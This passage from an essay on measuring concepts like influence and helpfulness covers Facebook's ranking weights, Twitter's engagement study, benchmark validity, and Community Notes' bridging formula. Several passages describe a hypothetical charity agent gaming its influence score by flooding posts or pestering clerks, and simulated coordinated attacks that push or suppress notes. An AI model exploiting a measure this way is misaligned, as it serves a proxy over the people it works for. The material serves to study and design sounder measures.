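This evidence suggests that the formula caused some of the anger, but it doesn't establish how much. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in changing the formula. Parties may also prefer to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism, which would have made people angrier anyway. The memo on clicks is more direct evidence of a bad incentive, though it concerns readers'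 behaviour rather than the effects of the ranking.

In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of "downstream MSI" in the formula for posts about civic matters and health. This component promoted posts that the system expected people further down a chain of reshares to comment on or share. Early tests had shown that weakening it reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further, and reported Zuckerberg's answer in a memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then, a fall in the score counted against a change meant to make the feed less harmful.

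Facebook had already cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and planned to reduce it to zero around October 2020. An internal document from July 2020 described a choice between 0 and 0.5, based on which was more "externally defendable". Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. In August 2021, it said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

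Facebook disputes much of the criticism. A spokeswoman told Metz that the target was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook tested versions of it in advance. Another spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions are decades older than the site. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Clegg (2021), then a vice president, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* and denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that a company may reasonably reject a proposal whose drawbacks are worse than the problem, but he did not discuss the weights. In an interview for Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, he said that Facebook was using more surveys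 of what people find meaningful, and that advertisers dislike appearing beside "incendiary, unpleasant material". Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists likes, comments, reshares and views among the signals that help it predict what is meaningful to each user.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what each user wanted to see, a comparison that Facebook's leaked documents don't make for its own ranking. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered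 questions about all the tweets, with the two lists mixed in random order.

The table shows the difference between the lists, in standard deviations. A positive figure means the ranked tweets scored higher than the newest ones.

| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | 0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | 0.24 |
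| Opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Own anger after reading | 0.27 |
| Own happiness after reading | 0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments showed that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users barely preferred the tweets it picked to the newest ones overall, and for political tweets they preferred the newest. Time on the site was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

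Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the same tweets, taking the ten each user most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter had ranked highest, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, presumably because many users don't mind it. Stated preferences are closer to what users want than engagement is, but a platform that optimised for them could still leave people hearing mostly from their own side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a good deal and users did not see more of their own side.

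The researchers had registered the study's main comparisons in advance, but this third list was an exploratory addition. It drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the engagement-based ranking had selected. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The newest tweets may have been angrier than they would have been without the ranking, because people learn what gets attention and write accordingly. In that case, the figures understate the ranking's effect.

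It is uncertain how long such effects last. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during an election campaign, Guess and co-authors found that the ranking had no significant effect on users' dislike of the other party over periods of up to three months. But the experiments changed only the participants' feeds, so parties and publishers kept writing posts for the ranking that everyone else still had.

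## Testing, limiting and revising a definition

Designers can look for weaknesses in a measure before a system starts to maximise it, limit how strongly the system optimises for it, and change it when people show that it is wrong. Each of these steps takes time or reduces performance somewhat, and many designers skip most of them.

### Tests before deployment

The first step is to write down the systematised concept, ideally with the people the measure will affect. Take the council that gives more consultation time to groups with little influence. If it invites tenants, landlords and officials to one meeting to define influence, the landlords' lawyer will probably do most of the talking. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, recommend the Delphi method for defining power because it makes it harder for one participant to dominate. Participants answer questions separately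 and anonymously. Facilitators summarise the ideas and the support for each, then ask everyone again, and repeat this until the answers stop changing. The answers may settle on two definitions instead of one, but the council then at least knows its options. Kim and colleagues also warn that facilitators who recruit through their own contacts tend to find like-minded people, and advise a second round of recruitment through other channels.

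Next, the designers can list cases whose scores they already know and check that the measure gets them right.

| Known case | Expected score | A measure that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An account that nobody heeds, reposted only by its owner's bots | Near zero | Klout |
| A senator who guesses the winning side and votes with it | Near zero | Dahl's M, estimated from votes |
| A commander whose troops always obey his one order | High | The influence reward |
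| A union that keeps a demolition plan off the agenda | High | A count of changed votes |

A list like this takes an afternoon to make. If the trustees can't agree on what a case should score, they have found a dispute about the concept before it is built into the software. But the list covers only the cases somebody thought of.

Comparing measures of the same concept can reveal other problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly did, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly or not at all. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, agreed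 better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may reason badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Whether two benchmarks both used a language-model judge predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same concept. So if the charity checks one judge's influence scores against another's, any agreement may come mostly from the shared method. Weak agreement is also hard to interpret, because a concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately. The full comparison took about 1,050 computing hours on high-end chips, but a designer could run a new benchmark on a few models and use the data Desai and colleagues released for the rest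 of the comparison.

A harsher test is to have an optimiser search for plans that score highly on the measure, and then read those plans. The charity could have its agent draft a thousand plans, score them all and give the top twenty to a trustee who knows the council. If those plans consist of pestering clerks, the trustees will find out before any plan is carried out. The search may still miss a way to exploit the measure that a more capable agent will find later.

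Researchers rarely do this much. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept | 78.2% |
| Defined it in a widely accepted way | about 41% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks for similar concepts | 35.2% |
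| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 41 per cent follows from Bean and colleagues' finding that 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. For a concept like harmlessness, a contested definition may be the only kind available, so this figure is less of a criticism than the figures below it. The experts also accepted fairly weak evidence of validity, such as designers suggesting that their benchmark captured users' intentions better. Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

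### Limits in the objective

After a measure passes these tests, the designer still has to decide how far the system should maximise it. The charity's agent had ten hours a week to divide between posts and meetings, and maximising posts alone reduced true influence to 3.2. Requiring at least five hours of meetings would have kept it at 6.7. Stopping at a threshold of six posts and spending the remaining hours in meetings would have kept it at 7.1, the highest possible.

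Both rules work because whoever wrote them knew that meetings matter. A constraint protects only what it specifies, and the agent may satisfy it in the easiest way, by spending five hours with a junior clerk. A threshold can also lead to excess, since an agent that must ensure six posts may publish twelve in case somebody deletes a few.

Soft maximisation, which Heitzig and Potham propose for their measure of human power, means choosing higher-scoring actions more often without always choosing the highest. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and a fault in the counter adds 20 points to the score of about one of them. An agent that always picks the top score gets a true value of about 1.0. An agent that picks at random from the ten highest scores chooses a plan with an inflated score only about one time in ten, and averages about 1.7. When the counter works properly, however, the second agent does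 worse than the first, with a value of 1.9 instead of 2.3.

The result depends heavily on the exact rule for choosing a plan. A common rule chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the plan's score and β sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. With β at 1, the agent would almost always pick a plan that scores 20 points more than the others. An agent that instead picks at random from the top ten every week will run about five faulty plans a year. This method also helps little when most of the high-scoring plans are bad, for instance because they all replace meetings with posts.

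Using several measures helps if their errors differ. Suppose the charity adds a second count of influence that is as noisy as the first, with independent errors. If neither counter has the fault, averaging the two raises the true value of the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans from about 2.3 to 2.6. If one of them does, taking the lower of the two scores removes its effect. But a second count that makes the same errors as the first adds nothing. Klout used more than 3,600 features but gave high scores to bots, because nearly all the features counted reactions. Every extra measure also needs its own tests, and somebody has to decide how much of one measure to give up for a gain in another.

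A designer can also withhold a measure from training and use it only to check the results. The agent might learn from press mentions and meetings, while the two former clerks study four randomly chosen weeks a year. If the agent's score rises and the clerks' count falls, the trustees should stop the agent. Gao and his co-authors could detect over-optimisation only because they had a "gold" model that the training did not use. The check becomes less reliable if people start selecting by the withheld measure. Trustees who try twenty versions of the agent and keep the one with the best count from the clerks have begun to optimise that count.

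It is also hard to withhold a measure from developers who want a high score on it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model's results on it. The company had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it kept the agreement, though this account doesn't show that it broke it.

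### A definition built to resist gaming

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, builds some of this protection into its definition of a helpful note. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula when the system still had that name. It predicts the rating that person u will give note n, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

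r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is this person's generosity, and i_n is the note's general helpfulness. The last term is for viewpoint. The person and the note each have a position on an axis, f_u and f_n, and the product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. Nobody tells the system who is on the left or the right. It finds the positions that best predict the ratings. A note passes if i_n is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, the same thresholds that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses.

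One camp's votes alone should not be enough, because the system can attribute them to viewpoint. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that when people with different viewpoints vote differently, the viewpoint term becomes large and the general term stays small. The fitting method also favours viewpoint over general helpfulness. For each rating, it adds 0.15 × i_n² and 0.03 × f_n² to the squared error it minimises, so it penalises general helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint.

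Suppose one camp is at 0.5 on the axis, the other is at −0.5, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. With these positions fixed, the formula gives the following results.

| How people rate the note | General helpfulness | Viewpoint | Passes 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps: "helpful" | 0.61 | 0 | Yes |
| One camp: "helpful"; the other doesn't vote | 0.29 | 0.73 | No |
| One camp: "helpful"; the other: "not helpful" | 0.17 | 0.89 | No |

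In the second case, ten thousand more votes from the same camp would still leave the score at about 0.3. The protection is weaker near the middle of the axis, where a unanimous camp at 0.2 would give the note a score of 0.52 with no votes from the other side. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases and explains that X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

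In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by such formulas were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by an earlier rule, which required 84 per cent of raters to find a note helpful, reduced agreement by 22 per cent. But Twitter also used this survey to choose the formula, which probably made it look more effective than it was. In the next survey, the formula's notes reduced agreement by 26 per cent.

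#### Accuracy

The formula measures agreement between camps, not accuracy, though the two seem to go together fairly well. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several studies in which crowds checked facts about as accurately as experts. *Community Notes* (2025) mentions research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. Part of this accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers, whose work volunteers often rely on, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

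Most misleading posts never get a published note. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 19,042 posts that people had asked about, and uses the chatbot Grok's verdicts to measure their accuracy. X displayed notes on 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6 per cent of those it judged accurate. The ratio between the two rates is encouraging, but 93 per cent of the inaccurate posts had no note. Grok can be wrong, and more than a third of the notes on "accurate" posts dealt with context or details without disputing the main claim.

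Some notes may go unpublished because the formula measures only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and official statistics. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those close to neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. If two people share the same politics but disagree about health agencies, the formula doesn't count their agreement on a note as bridging a divide.

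Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish more of these notes, since some may simply be less helpful. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, say one reason to keep to a single axis is that, with more, the formula might reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for a certain tone or sense of humour.

#### Speed

Establishing agreement takes time. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that notes take an average of 15 hours to appear, by which time a post has typically reached 80 per cent of its audience. Much of the delay comes before anyone can vote. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found a median of 9.7 hours before somebody wrote a note.

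For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. It also reports that 87.9 per cent of notes never got enough votes to reach a verdict. In a later set of health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours to the first note and another 6.4 to 7.3 hours to a verdict. Volunteers may have become faster at writing notes but not much faster at agreeing on them, though the two samples may not be comparable.

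#### Manipulation

Selvam and colleagues also attacked the formula in simulations based on real ratings. They estimate that a coordinated group posing as people who disagree could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, using fewer than ten extra ratings for each. They found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, a flaw that checking the formula against a list of known cases might have revealed. The simulations left out X's other safeguards, such as its search for accounts that vote suspiciously alike, so a real attack would probably be harder.

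As another safeguard, X now recalculates each note's score from ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the original score. Attackers then can't rely on choosing which notes they rate. Selvam and colleagues preferred this safeguard to a higher threshold, which would delay good notes, and to stricter identity checks, which would exclude honest volunteers.

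Attackers can also try to suppress notes, since a rule that requires approval from both camps gives each camp something close to a veto. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes more than 15,000 simulated data sets. In the worst cases, coordinated raters kept nearly all helpful notes from appearing.

### Appeals, revisions and measures for diagnosis only

Tests before deployment won't find every problem, so people need a way to object afterwards. If a tenants' group complains that the council missed two of its rejected proposals, a clerk can check the records. But a complaint that success rates overstate the influence of groups that ask for little has to go to someone with the authority to change the definition. Groups with the least influence may also be the least likely to complain, so the council shouldn't take their silence as agreement.

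Complaints may not be enough to get a definition changed. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues expected to add more viewpoint axes as the number of volunteers grew, but the formula still had only one when Andreou and Sirivianos tested it in 2026. A revision date set in advance would have made X decide whether to add them or explain why it was waiting. Fixed dates also make it harder to change a definition just because this year's score is embarrassing. Revision breaks the comparison with earlier years unless somebody calculates scores under both versions for a while.

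Another option is to use a measure for diagnosis only, without telling any person or system to raise or lower it. Kim and colleagues intend their AI Power Disparity Index to work this way. Their 2025 paper is a proposal, and the experts who would choose the indicators have yet to do so. The index would track the power that universities, civil society, technology companies and governments have over one another. For every pair, A and B, it would describe

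- the resources A can draw on
- the means by which A uses them
- the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect
- how far A can change the probability of each response
- what it costs A to exert influence
- what it costs B to comply.

Kim and colleagues, who propose an AI Power Disparity Index (AI-PDI), doubt that one number could describe an actor's total power, because strength in one respect may not be comparable with strength in another. They also say the goal is "not to reduce the AI-PDI to zero", since governments, for example, should have more power over regulation than companies do.

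Preventing the index from becoming a target may be difficult. Kim and colleagues hope that policymakers will use it to decide when to intervene, much as American competition authorities use an index of market concentration, and that companies will respond by reducing disparities. A company that expects this has a reason to improve its score. One of their example indicators of an actor's means of influencing the political agenda is the number of press releases it issues. They admit that this number captures such influence poorly, and a company could halve it without losing any power.

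### Whether to optimise such concepts at all

Some critics think better measures do not solve the problem. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four co-authors describe traps for engineers who separate a problem from its social setting. One trap is to assume that a formula can capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which depends on procedure and context and is open to dispute. Another is to overlook that the best solution may involve no technology. On this view, the charity's trustees learn why they want influence by arguing about cases like the demolition plan, and adopting a fixed number would end that argument too early.

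In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that people and their relationships keep changing and are never fully determined, while machine learning sorts them into stable categories. The patterns it finds are often old conventions and stereotypes, so acting on its predictions harms marginalized people most. Branford and Kraft add that a measure can become an accepted standard despite known flaws. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that developers use to test language models for toxic language even though its automatic scorer has well-documented biases.

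The usual reply is that automated systems apply definitions anyway. Even when nobody agrees on a definition, Jacobs writes, "something is still being implemented". Her example is a hiring or promotion tool that uses past salary to measure an employee's quality. The tool's makers have defined quality, even if they never wrote the definition down, and have built existing gender pay gaps into it. If they state the definition, employees can challenge it.

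This reply is convincing when a system has to act on the concept anyway. X, for example, needed some rule for deciding which notes to show. Publishing its formula and the ratings let outsiders discover that the formula misses a second kind of disagreement, but it also helps attackers.

The reply is weaker as a defence of maximising. The charity could define influence, measure it once a year, and give its agent only ordinary tasks, such as drafting a briefing on evictions or finding out which councillors are undecided. The agent would then not need a numerical measure of influence. The charity would lose whatever an optimiser might have found, and the director would still choose each week's tasks using her own, partly unstated idea of influence. But a trustee could change the director's mind about influence in conversation, without anyone having to rewrite a target.

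Stating a definition also does little for people who can't challenge it. If the council publishes its formula but doesn't have to answer objections, the tenants will know why they get less consultation time but still be unable to change it.
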